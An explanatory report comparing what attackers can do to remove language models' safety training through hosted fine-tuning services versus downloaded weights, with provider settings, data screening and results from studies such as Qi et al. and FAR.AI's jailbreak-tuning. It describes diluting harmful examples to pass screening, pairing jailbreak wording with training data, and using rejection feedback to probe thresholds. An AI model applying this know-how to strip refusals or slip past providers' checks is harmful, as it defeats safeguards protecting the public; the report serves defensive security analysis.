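# Attacker capabilities under hosted fine-tuning APIs compared with full weight access

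## Two ways to retrain a model: a provider's service and downloaded weights

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained language model. Businesses use it to teach a model their tone, file formats or the details of a trade. It can also remove behaviors the developer deliberately trained into the model, especially refusing dangerous requests, which worries people who defend models.

A customer can get a retrained model in two ways. Some developers keep the model on their own machines and retrain it to order through an online service (hosted fine-tuning). Others publish the model's weights, and anyone with a copy can change them at will (full weight access). A thief with a stolen copy of an unpublished model would have the same access. Full weight access gives an attacker more control than hosted fine-tuning does. Defenders need to know how many attacks on safety training still work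 through hosted fine-tuning, where the provider keeps part of that control.

### Weights, refusal and the loss

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Numbers called weights, or parameters, determine this computation. Current open models have between a billion and more than a trillion of them. The weights contain what the model has learned, and the code that uses them is short and mostly public, so a person with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

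Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which supplies its knowledge. Later, in safety training, they show the model examples of good behaviour, or reward the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines requests for, say, help with fraud. When the model refuses, it gives a high probability to "I can't help with that" and a low one to the instructions the user wanted, even where it has the knowledge to write them.

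Fine-tuning changes those probabilities. In the simplest version the customer supplies pairs of a prompt x and a wanted answer y, and training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log p(y | x; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a model with those weights assigns to y given x, and the sum runs over the examples. An answer with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so unlikely answers dominate the loss at first.

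Training lowers the loss in small steps. The computer takes a batch of examples and works out the gradient ∇L(θ), which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. Then it moves every weight slightly the other way:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. Both formulas are the same whether y is a product description or something the developer taught the model to withhold. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same loss for a model behind an API and for a downloaded one.

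This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The customer has to write or collect those answers, though the model usually generalises beyond them.

Preference fine-tuning, usually done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The customer marks one answer in each pair as better, and training raises its probability relative to the other's.

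In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program or model that scores answers. The model being trained writes several answers to each prompt. The platform then updates that model's weights according to the scores, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains.

### The same job on each route

Suppose a shop wants a model to answer warranty questions in its own style, and has a few hundred good answers on file. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, describes how such a job runs on a hosted service. (OpenAI is closing this one: according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, newcomers have been unable to start jobs since 7 May 2026, and existing customers lose the option on 6 January 2027.)

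The shop first uploads a file of example conversations. It chooses every word in that file, and after the upload the provider has a copy and can inspect it.

The provider then checks the data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which dates from the time of GPT-4o, describes automatic software that rates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm before training starts. If the data exceeds a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

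To start training, the shop specifies its training file, a base model and a method, and it may adjust a few settings. The provider's code does the rest, including computing the loss and updating the weights. While the job runs, the shop can see its status and some summary figures, such as the loss on validation data. Only the provider has the new weights.

The shop then tests the model on examples it held back from training, and the provider checks it for safety. OpenAI assesses the model in 13 categories, from harassment to illicit advice, and blocks deployment if too many answers in any one category fail. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model and logs only whether it is deployable.

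If the model passes, the shop receives an identifier to put in its API requests, but never the weights. The model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can filter prompts and answers or withdraw the model long after training ends.

With an open model, the shop downloads the weights and does all of this itself. It doesn't upload its data to a provider, so nobody else checks it. The shop chooses the training code, the loss and which weights to update. It can also pause training, inspect the model's internals, change individual values by hand and then resume. It decides whether to test the model for safety. It runs the finished model on its own or rented computers, and the developer sees none of the prompts.

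A developer that releases a model's weights can still restrict their use by contract. The *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, binds anyone who downloads the weights it covers, but a licence cannot stop a training run. Many technical defences cannot stop one either. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how well models withstand tampering, points out that defences which act during fine-tuning, or repair the model afterwards, assume that a provider controls the training. Downloaded weights keep only the protection that the developer trained in before release.

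But the shop now has to find the hardware and the skill, which is hard for the largest models. A low-level training API removes much of this difficulty. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* is one such service for open models, some with more than a trillion parameters. The customer writes the training loop, including the loss function, and runs it on an ordinary computer. The loop calls the provider's machines to compute gradients from the customer's data and loss, apply updates, draw sample answers, and save the state. The service trains only small added matrices (LoRA) and leaves the original weights unchanged, but within that limit the customer controls the algorithm, and can download the trained weights at the end.

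The data and samples in such a service pass through the provider's machines. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* let the company monitor them by automated or manual review but don't require it to. Once the customer downloads the retrained model, the provider can no longer monitor its use. Because the base models are open, refusing to serve someone denies them little more than convenient hardware.

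| | Hosted fine-tuning | Low-level training API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer writes it; provider can read and reject it | Customer writes it; provider can read it | User writes it; no provider sees it |
| Loss and training loop | Provider decides, apart from a few settings | Customer decides | User decides |
| Trained weights | Provider keeps them | Customer can download them | User has them from the start |
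| Safety test before use | Provider can run one and block the model | Provider may review, with no duty to | Only if the user runs one |
| Later prompts and answers | Pass through the provider | Pass through the provider until the customer leaves with the weights | Stay with the user |

### What the attacker wants

The attacker considered here is a user who wants a model to comply with harmful requests and remain capable enough to be useful. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers into four types by access. This user could be either of two types, one who can read and modify the weights or one who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and observe the output. The other two types slip bad examples into data that others will train on, or publish a sabotaged adapter for others to install. They target somebody else's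 model, and defending against them is a different problem.

The second half of the goal, keeping the model capable, is easy to neglect. Training that makes a model incoherent also ends its refusals, so a test that only counts refusals would record a complete success. A similar problem had occurred in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. One attack on GPT-4, translating the request into Scots Gaelic, had a published success rate of 43%. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) retried it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

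Their remedy was the StrongREJECT score. A second language model reads the harmful request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal (1) or not (0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Refusals and answers with no content score 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625, the average of its rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.5. Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT scores with the verdicts of five human labellers on 1,361 answers. A search for refusal phrases overrated the attacks by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while StrongREJECT was off by about 0.01.

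The benchmark's 313 requests are enough to estimate an attack's average score to within about 0.05 in the worst case (with 90% confidence), so gaps of a few hundredths between attacks mean little. The benchmark also rates each answer as a whole, and a convincing answer can be wrong. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes a newer evaluator, JADES, which breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each.

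The StrongREJECT score takes answer quality into account, but a separate capability test is still needed because the requests are easy by design. Souly and colleagues chose ones that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a badly damaged model can still score respectably. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the training settings that gave the highest StrongREJECT score and ignored everything else, full fine-tuning lowered the open model Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. The model looked dangerous by its StrongREJECT score alone, but it had lost most of the capability that would make it useful to an attacker.

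They therefore count an attack only if the model's MMLU-Pro score falls by no more than 10% of its starting value, which for Qwen3-8B means staying above roughly 53%. The benchmark is a fairly good stand-in for general capability. When it dropped by 10% or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each dropped by at least 10% too in 79–89% of cases. The limit did not greatly hinder attackers with the weights. For each of the 21 open models they tested, at least one attack stayed within it and scored above 0.74.

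### The first results, from 2023

In 2023, Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues tried the same attack on both models. They trained each on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested it on 330 other harmful instructions covering 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

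"Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!" reports that training on ten harmful examples raised the rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. With a hundred examples, the rates reached 91.8% and 80.0%. OpenAI's service let the researchers set only the number of training epochs, and the ten-example job cost less than $0.20. On Llama 2 they updated every weight, and the ten-example run took five gradient steps. They took these results as a sign that safety training had changed the models only superficially.

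OpenAI's data checks did not stop the jobs. A different set of ten examples, none openly harmful, raised the rate to 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and as high as 72.1% on Llama 2. Even Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama 2.

These rates come from a GPT-4 judge rather than StrongREJECT, and they are probably somewhat high. Souly and colleagues compared this judge with human labellers and found that it overrated jailbreaks by 0.21 on average. A bias of that size cannot account for a rise from 1.8% to 88.8%. The larger rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo does not show that the hosted route is more dangerous, because the two models differed in size and safety training, and nobody outside OpenAI could see how the training on its service worked.

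## What today's fine-tuning services let a customer set

When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023, OpenAI's service let them set only the number of epochs. Hosted services have since given customers more training methods and settings, but the choice of closed models is limited. OpenAI is closing its service, and the leading companies' newest top models are mostly unavailable for tuning.

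### OpenAI's wind-down

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI notified developers that organisations that had never run a job on its self-serve fine-tuning platform could no longer start one. On 2 July it extended this restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gave no reason for the closure in its notice.

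Models that customers have already fine-tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on 5 January 2027 will have nine days to use the resulting model.

These dates limit an attacker more than the allowed range of any setting does. An attacker can no longer open a new account and submit a job, and would have to belong to an organisation that already uses a tuned model, or control its account.

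The notice covers only OpenAI's own platform. Microsoft also retrains models for customers through its Foundry platform, with the data screening and safety test described earlier, and OpenAI's dates do not establish what those customers can still tune.

### Which closed models outsiders can tune

Google offers the most recent models for fine-tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after that model's release. Reinforcement fine-tuning covers only 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*.

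Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line. Google also released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and their launch entries do not mention tuning.

Even a cheaper model can be capable enough to concern defenders. Gemini 3.8 Flash is the default model in CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing security flaws in code. Google Cloud restricts a cybersecurity version of the model to approved customers, but supervised fine-tuning of the ordinary version is generally available.

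Amazon Bedrock is the model service of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The main list of tunable models in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. The others are Amazon's own models, including Nova 2 Lite, and Meta's open Llama models up to version 3.3.

*Create fine-tuning job*, OpenAI's technical reference for its fine-tuning service, lists GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two older models, but none from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 generations. An attacker therefore has no documented self-serve way to retrain any of the newest top models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and would have to use an older or smaller closed model, or an open one.

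### Settings and their ranges

Most of these services accept the same few numbers. The batch size B is the number of examples that go into each update of the weights. With N examples and E epochs, it determines how many updates a supervised job makes:

updates ≈ N × E / B

Some services let the customer set the learning rate η directly. Others choose a base rate η_base and accept a multiplier m, so that η = m × η_base. With a multiplier, the customer knows how far the job departs from the provider's recommendation, but not the actual rate unless the provider publishes η_base.

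Adapter size, or rank, sets the size of the matrices that LoRA training adds. A larger adapter has more trainable parameters, so it can learn a more complex change.

| | OpenAI | Gemini on Google Cloud | Open models on Google Cloud | Amazon Bedrock | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and older ones named in the reference | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma, Qwen, Llama, GLM | Nova, Llama, Claude 3 Haiku; two more open models for reinforcement only | Open models, including Kimi K2 |
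| Methods | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Supervised, distillation | Supervised, reinforcement | Whatever the customer programs |
| Dataset limits | None in the job reference | For preference tuning, 1 GB and 10 million examples | For most models, 8,192 tokens per example | For reinforcement of Nova, 20,000 prompts | None stated |
| Epochs | 1–50 | Customer sets; no range stated | Customer sets; no range stated | Nova 1–5; Claude 3 and Llama 3.2 1–10; reinforcement 1–50 | In the customer's code |
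| Batch size | 1–256 | Reinforcement only | Customer sets | Claude 3 4–256; Llama 3.2 always 1; reinforcement 16–512 | In the customer's code |
| Learning rate | Multiplier above 0 | Multiplier | Multiplier or actual rate | Nova 0.000001–0.0001; reinforcement 0.0000001–0.001; Claude 3 multiplier | In the customer's code |
| Adapter size | No setting | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 for preference tuning | Adapter or all weights, depending on the model | No setting | LoRA only |
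| Customer receives | Model identifier | Model name and endpoint | Weight files | Model identifier | Trained adapter |
| Weights downloadable | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Date of documentation | Undated; notices up to November 2026 | Settings 12 November 2026; release notes to 23 November | Undated | Mostly undated; open-model announcement February 2026 | Launch report December 2025; model policy July 2026 |

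OpenAI lets customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning-rate multiplier within wide ranges. With 1,000 examples, a customer can train for as few as 4 updates (one epoch in batches of 256) or as many as 50,000 (50 epochs, one example at a time). The learning-rate multiplier must be greater than zero and has no stated maximum. Each setting defaults to "auto", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

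For preference jobs, OpenAI adds a setting called beta, which can take any value above 0 up to 2. Beta sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the version that training started from. A low beta lets the customer's preferences override the original behaviour more freely. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* describes a beta setting for Google's preference jobs too.

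For supervised jobs on Gemini, the customer can set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. The multiplier defaults to 1, and the default number of epochs depends on dataset size, according to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*. Google Cloud's *Class SupervisedHyperParameters (2.9.0)*, updated on 12 November 2026, lists batch size and the actual learning rate as settings for open models only.

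That restriction does not apply to reinforcement jobs. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Quickstart* sets a batch size for Gemini 3.5 Flash and the number of answers the model writes to each prompt.

The adapter sizes in the table come from Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. An older Google Cloud guide lists the same five sizes for supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite, but only sizes up to 8 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both guides allow up to 10 million text examples in a file of up to 1 GB. In practice the file size is the limit, because 10 million examples would fit only if they averaged about 100 bytes each. The older guide also allows up to 300,000 examples that include images, audio or video.

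On Bedrock, the allowed hyperparameter ranges vary by model. For Claude 3, the customer can train for at most ten epochs with a batch size of at least four, according to AWS's *Anthropic Claude 3 model customization hyperparameters*, so 1,000 examples allow at most 2,500 updates. For Llama 3.2, AWS's *Meta Llama 3.2 model customization hyperparameters* lists a fixed batch size of one, so ten epochs on 1,000 examples give 10,000 updates.

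According to an older AWS guide, *Selecting hyperparameters*, customers can train Amazon's own Nova models for at most five epochs and set the learning rate between a tenth of and ten times its default. These limits are narrower than OpenAI's, but five epochs is still an ordinary amount of training, and the ten-example attack by Qi and colleagues on Llama 2 took only five updates in total.

Reinforcement jobs have different limits. Under AWS's *RFTHyperParameters*, customers can vary the learning rate by a factor of 10,000 and have the model write 2 to 16 answers per prompt. AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning* gives a maximum of 20,000 prompts. In February 2026 AWS extended the method to two open models, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, using grading code that the customer writes. The announcement, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for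 open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), adds that customers can test intermediate checkpoints, copies of the model saved partway through training.

Google also saves checkpoints, and customers can compare them and keep the best. This gives users of a closed model a little of the freedom that people with the weights have. They cannot inspect a checkpoint's weights, but they can prompt checkpoints from different stages of training and look for the balance of new behaviour and general ability they want.

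A limit on one job may not limit total training. Google Cloud lets customers run more supervised epochs on a model they have already tuned, or follow supervised training with reinforcement learning. A provider that wants to limit how much a customer can change a model would have to count training across jobs.

### Hosted services that hand over the weights

A provider can host the training and still give the customer the resulting weights. Google does this for open models but keeps Gemini's weights.

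Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes a service in which the customer uploads data and picks a few settings, much as for Gemini, and Google's code runs the training. When training ends, Google writes the model's weight files, with up to ten checkpoints, to the customer's cloud storage. The customer can run the model on Google's machines or export it and run it elsewhere, where Google can't monitor it.

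Google's fine-tuning service lets customers update every weight, instead of training an adapter, for some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. For newer models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 27B, it offers only adapters. Customers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model on answers generated by a larger open model.

Google lets customers start from a version of a model other than the developer's. It accepts any model with the same architecture as a supported one, including one from a public repository such as Hugging Face. Somebody may already have removed the safety training from such a model, so a provider that wants to know how a fine-tuning job changed a model's refusals would have to test the model both before and after training.

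A customer can retrain open models such as Llama on Bedrock, but then calls the result through an AWS identifier and, for most models other than Nova, must buy reserved capacity to use it, according to AWS's *How do I resolve errors when I fine-tune models on Amazon Bedrock?*. AWS can therefore continue to monitor how the customer uses the retrained model. This restrains an attacker very little when the base model is open, but more with Claude 3 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not published. AWS trains a private copy of Haiku for each customer inside its own systems.

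### Tinker's training loop

Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's low-level training API, became generally available on 12 December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*, 2025).

On the other services, the customer submits a job and waits. A Tinker customer runs the training loop from their own Python program, which sets the number of epochs, batch size and learning rate. During training, the program can use answers from the partly trained model to decide whether to lower the learning rate, switch to other data, change the loss, or go back to a saved state.

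Tinker's customers write their training code as if for a single processor, and the service spreads the work over many graphics cards. SiliconANGLE points out that optimising such code by hand usually takes highly specialised skills. The models available at launch included the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

A Tinker customer controls more than the table shows. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* covers three reinforcement learning settings that the customer can tune: group size, advantage normalisation and a KL penalty.

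Group size is the number of answers the model writes to each prompt. Advantage normalisation rescales their scores so that training responds to how an answer compares with the others. If four answers to one prompt score 0, 0, 1 and 3, a simple version subtracts their average of 1 to give −1, −1, 0 and 2. Training then makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely.

The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. In its usual form, training maximises

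average score − β × average of log [ p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x; θ₀) ]

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, θ for the current ones, and both averages run over answers y that the current model writes. If an answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.2, that answer adds log 4, or about 1.4, to the second average. An answer that the original model almost never gave costs much more. At 0.001 before training and 0.5 after it, the figure is 6.2.

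A model with good safety training almost never complies with a harmful request, so a strong KL penalty would hinder training that removes its refusals. On Tinker, the customer decides whether to apply a penalty and how strong to make it. The eight settings in AWS's *RFTHyperParameters* and the nine in Google's *Interface ReinforcementTuningHyperParameters* do not include a KL penalty. If those services apply one, the provider controls it. Providers could use that control as a defence, though this would make it harder for honest customers to make large changes in behaviour when they need them.

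Tinker limits customers to training LoRA adapters for the models it supports. Once they download an adapter and combine it with the public base model on their own hardware, they can change any weight.

The remaining limits are contractual. Thinking Machines Lab forbids users from disabling or removing the safeguards built into models whose weights it publishes itself, whether users work through Tinker or on a downloaded copy.

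## Training data: size limits, content checks and the dose of harmful examples

On a hosted service, most of an attacker's influence comes through the training file. The customer writes the whole file, but the provider controls most of the rest of the training.

A provider can limit how many examples a training file holds, what they may contain, and what share of them may be harmful. Someone with downloaded weights faces none of these limits and can train on any number of harmful answers and nothing else.

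### How many examples

Limits on dataset size hardly hinder an attacker. Qi and colleagues used ten examples in their 2023 attack, which is also the minimum OpenAI accepts. OpenAI advises customers to start with 50 good examples, and Google Cloud recommends at least 100 to 500 for Gemini. A cap low enough to block the 2023 attack would also block every honest customer, and providers' published caps are in the thousands or millions of examples.

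### What the examples may contain

Dataset screening is the provider's automatic check of uploaded data, and Microsoft documents its version most fully. Microsoft runs the check during data import and does not charge for a job that fails it, so a customer whose data is rejected loses only time. None of the check's four categories, which include violence and self-harm, specifically covers instructions for breaking the law. OpenAI's test of the finished model includes such a category, called "illicit".

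OpenAI's screening appears to tolerate a few training examples that violate its policies. A customer's post on the company's developer forum, *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, quotes a rejection message that lists "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies" as one reason for blocking a file.

A provider would find it hard to avoid accepting some files with flagged examples. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, a harmless file of 3,000 examples will have three false flags on average and only a 5% chance of having none. Rejecting every file with a flag would turn away nearly all customers with files of that size.

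Customers already complain about wrongful rejections. The customer who quoted OpenAI's message had used the same data in earlier jobs without trouble. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another customer reports that the fine-tuning service rejected a file in which OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged hardly anything. These are individual complaints, too limited to give an error rate.

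Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, wrote on behalf of an organisation that had Microsoft's approval to modify the content filters on its deployed models. The approval did not cover training data, and Microsoft's screening rejected the organisation's training file for violence, even though the organisation needed the flagged examples to build its classifier.

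Classifiers like this are a common use of fine-tuning. When Anthropic announced tuning for its small model Claude 3 Haiku, its main example was a model that moderates comments on internet forums. According to *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, tuning raised the model's accuracy from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training file for such a model has to include insults and threats, each paired with an answer that is harmless because it is only a label. A filter that looks for hateful or violent text would flag the file. To distinguish it from an attack, the filter has to check whether each answer is harmful given its prompt.

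The rejection Ayala received also listed the line numbers of flagged examples. An honest customer needs these to fix a file, but an attacker can use them to learn something about where the threshold lies.

When FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in California, tested the main fine-tuning services in 2025, OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock screened training data, but Google's Vertex AI accepted openly harmful files for Gemini. Google Cloud's current steps for creating a supervised fine-tuning job include no content check. A provider can screen without announcing it, so only a new test would show whether Google still accepts such files.

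### What share may be harmful

If screening tolerates a few harmful examples, the attacker has to decide how many to include. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defense for hosted services, uses the same setup as most researchers, in which a certain share of the examples in the customer's file are harmful and the provider is assumed to be unable to separate them from the rest.

Call the number of examples N and the harmful share h, so that the file holds H = h × N harmful examples. With E epochs and batches of B examples, training makes about N × E / B updates. In an average update, the harmful examples supply a share h of the gradient and move the weights by about η × h × g, where η is the learning rate and g the average gradient of the loss on a harmful example. Over the whole job this adds up to

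(N × E / B) × η × h × g = η × E × H × g / B

The result does not depend on the file size, N, because harmless examples weaken the harmful part of each update but lengthen the training by the same factor. On this estimate, limiting the share of harmful examples does not limit their total effect, and a provider would also have to limit their number.

The estimate is rough because the gradient g changes as the model learns, and the harmless examples may undo part of the damage, particularly if some of them show the model refusing. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much a small dose of harmful examples affects a real model.

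### FAR.AI's experiments

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from FAR.AI, is the widest test so far. It covers attacks on five OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the mini versions of both, and the older GPT-4), three Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash) and Claude 3 Haiku. The researchers could afford only some of the experiments on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also ran tests on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where they controlled everything.

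In the main experiments, the researchers trained each model for three epochs on a file containing 100 harmful examples, each a dangerous request with a detailed, compliant answer. These made up a small share of the file, and the rest was harmless. The researchers needed this mixture to get past screening at OpenAI and Amazon, and they used the same share on Gemini to keep the results comparable. A job on a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

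They then gave each model 60 StrongREJECT requests and had GPT-4o mini score the answers. With so few requests, an average score can be off by about 0.11, roughly twice the possible error on the full benchmark. Small differences between models or attacks therefore mean little.

Murphy and colleagues compared two kinds of harmful training data with the same number of harmful examples. The first pairs each harmful request with an answer, as in the 2023 attack. The second, which they call jailbreak-tuning, also adds the wording of a known jailbreak to every harmful request, and the attacker uses the same wording when prompting the fine-tuned model.

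On GPT-4o, the plain examples produced a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35. The strongest type of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on nearly every model, including Claude 3 Haiku. This result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's assurance, when it launched the service, that its tuning technique preserves the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. Jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning scored lower. Several strong ones stayed below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models.

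The difference was largest on GPT-4 at a lower dose. After three epochs on plain harmful examples, the model still refused 94.8% of requests and scored 0.03. With the same share of harmful examples and one particular form of added wording, it refused 39.2% and scored 0.46, even though that wording was not an effective jailbreak when used as a prompt. A provider therefore cannot judge how dangerous a file is just by counting its harmful examples.

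It is still unclear why the wording matters so much. In their interim report *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) suggested that the wording concentrates the training on one weak point in the model's safety, while plain examples spread their effect more widely. By July they still had no full explanation. Their suggestion fits one result, in which GPT-4's replies to ordinary harmful requests changed little and it complied mainly when the trained wording was present. Safety tests after training would have to account for this.

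### From a small share to an all-harmful file

Because Google did not screen the data, Murphy and colleagues could also train Gemini on entirely harmful files, which attackers would choose if there were no screening. Comparing these with the diluted files that attackers need to pass screening is the closest they came to measuring what screening achieves.

The all-harmful file produced the more harmful model. On Gemini 1.5 Flash it raised the StrongREJECT score by around 50 percentage points (0.5 on its scale). On the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash the gain was only 10 to 20 points, depending on the jailbreak. The smaller of these gains is close to the margin of error for 60 requests, though the comparison is somewhat more reliable because both versions received the same requests.

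Murphy and colleagues attribute the difference to how quickly each model learns. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already close to the highest possible score after the small dose, so more harmful data could add little. Gemini 1.5 Flash learned more slowly and needed the extra data. Screening strict enough to protect 1.5 Flash would therefore have been too lax for 2.0 Flash. The researchers propose that providers set the sensitivity of their checks according to how susceptible each model is.

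The interim report allows a rougher comparison across services. It lists 100 harmful examples for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, 5,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 1,500 for an open 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. None of these models scored above 0.06 before training, and all four scored above 0.8 afterwards. Having the weights or using a service without screening allowed 15 to 50 times as many harmful examples, but all the scores were so close to the maximum that any benefit from the extra examples would be hard to detect.

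More training can also defeat the attacker's purpose. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 0.93 and refused only 1.7% of requests, but the researchers read its answers and found that it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. They reported a different version as their main result.

### Varying the dose on open models

With Llama and Qwen, Murphy and colleagues could vary the dose of harmful examples systematically. They tested four doses, from 10 to 100 harmful examples in a file of constant size, at five learning rates each. They scored the model after each of five epochs, which gives 100 measurements for every type of harmful data on each model.

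The models became more harmful with a larger share of harmful examples, a higher learning rate or more epochs. Every type of data did little damage when all three were low, and about the maximum measurable damage when all three were high. Wording mattered at intermediate settings, where the strongest jailbreak-tuning removed refusals at doses at which plain examples were much less effective. In the best case for the attacker, ten harmful examples removed almost all refusals. Files with no harmful examples had a limited effect that barely changed with the settings.

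These tests can't separate the effect of the share of harmful examples from the effect of their number, because the file stayed the same size and both rose together. The same seems to be true of the comparison on Gemini. The calculation above predicts that only the number matters. Checking this would require keeping the number fixed while varying the amount of harmless data, and providers would then know which of the two to limit.

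### What happened to general knowledge

Murphy and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions less capable by testing them on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini got worse under every kind of fine-tuning. The other three scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before it, and jailbreak-tuning never lowered scores more than fine-tuning on plain harmful data did.

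With 570 questions, a score around 80% is uncertain by about three points either way, so small losses could have gone unnoticed. MMLU also does not measure skill at harmful tasks, and StrongREJECT does not check that answers are correct. The experiments therefore show that three of the four models kept their general knowledge and answered harmful requests readily, but not how much those answers would help a criminal, as the researchers acknowledge. The experiments also used almost only single questions and answers, so they provide little evidence about models that carry out long tasks with tools.

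### Which of these models customers can still tune

Most of the closed models in the study have disappeared or are about to.

| Models | Data screening when tested | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | OpenAI's remaining customers can tune them until 6 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Yes | Through Microsoft, for customers who started by 31 March 2026 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Shut down on 23 October 2026 |
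| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro | No | Retired by 24 September 2025 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | Retirement set for 1 June 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Yes | On Amazon Bedrock's list of tunable models |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B | None | Downloaded copies stay in use |

The dates for GPT-4 come from OpenAI and those for Gemini from Google Cloud. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider to tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, although GPT-4o mini still appears in OpenAI's job reference. Microsoft promised to keep training on GPT-4o available until at least the end of September 2026 and the tuned models usable until 31 March 2027. AWS still lists Claude 3 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, so Anthropic's schedule does not determine when AWS will stop offering the model.

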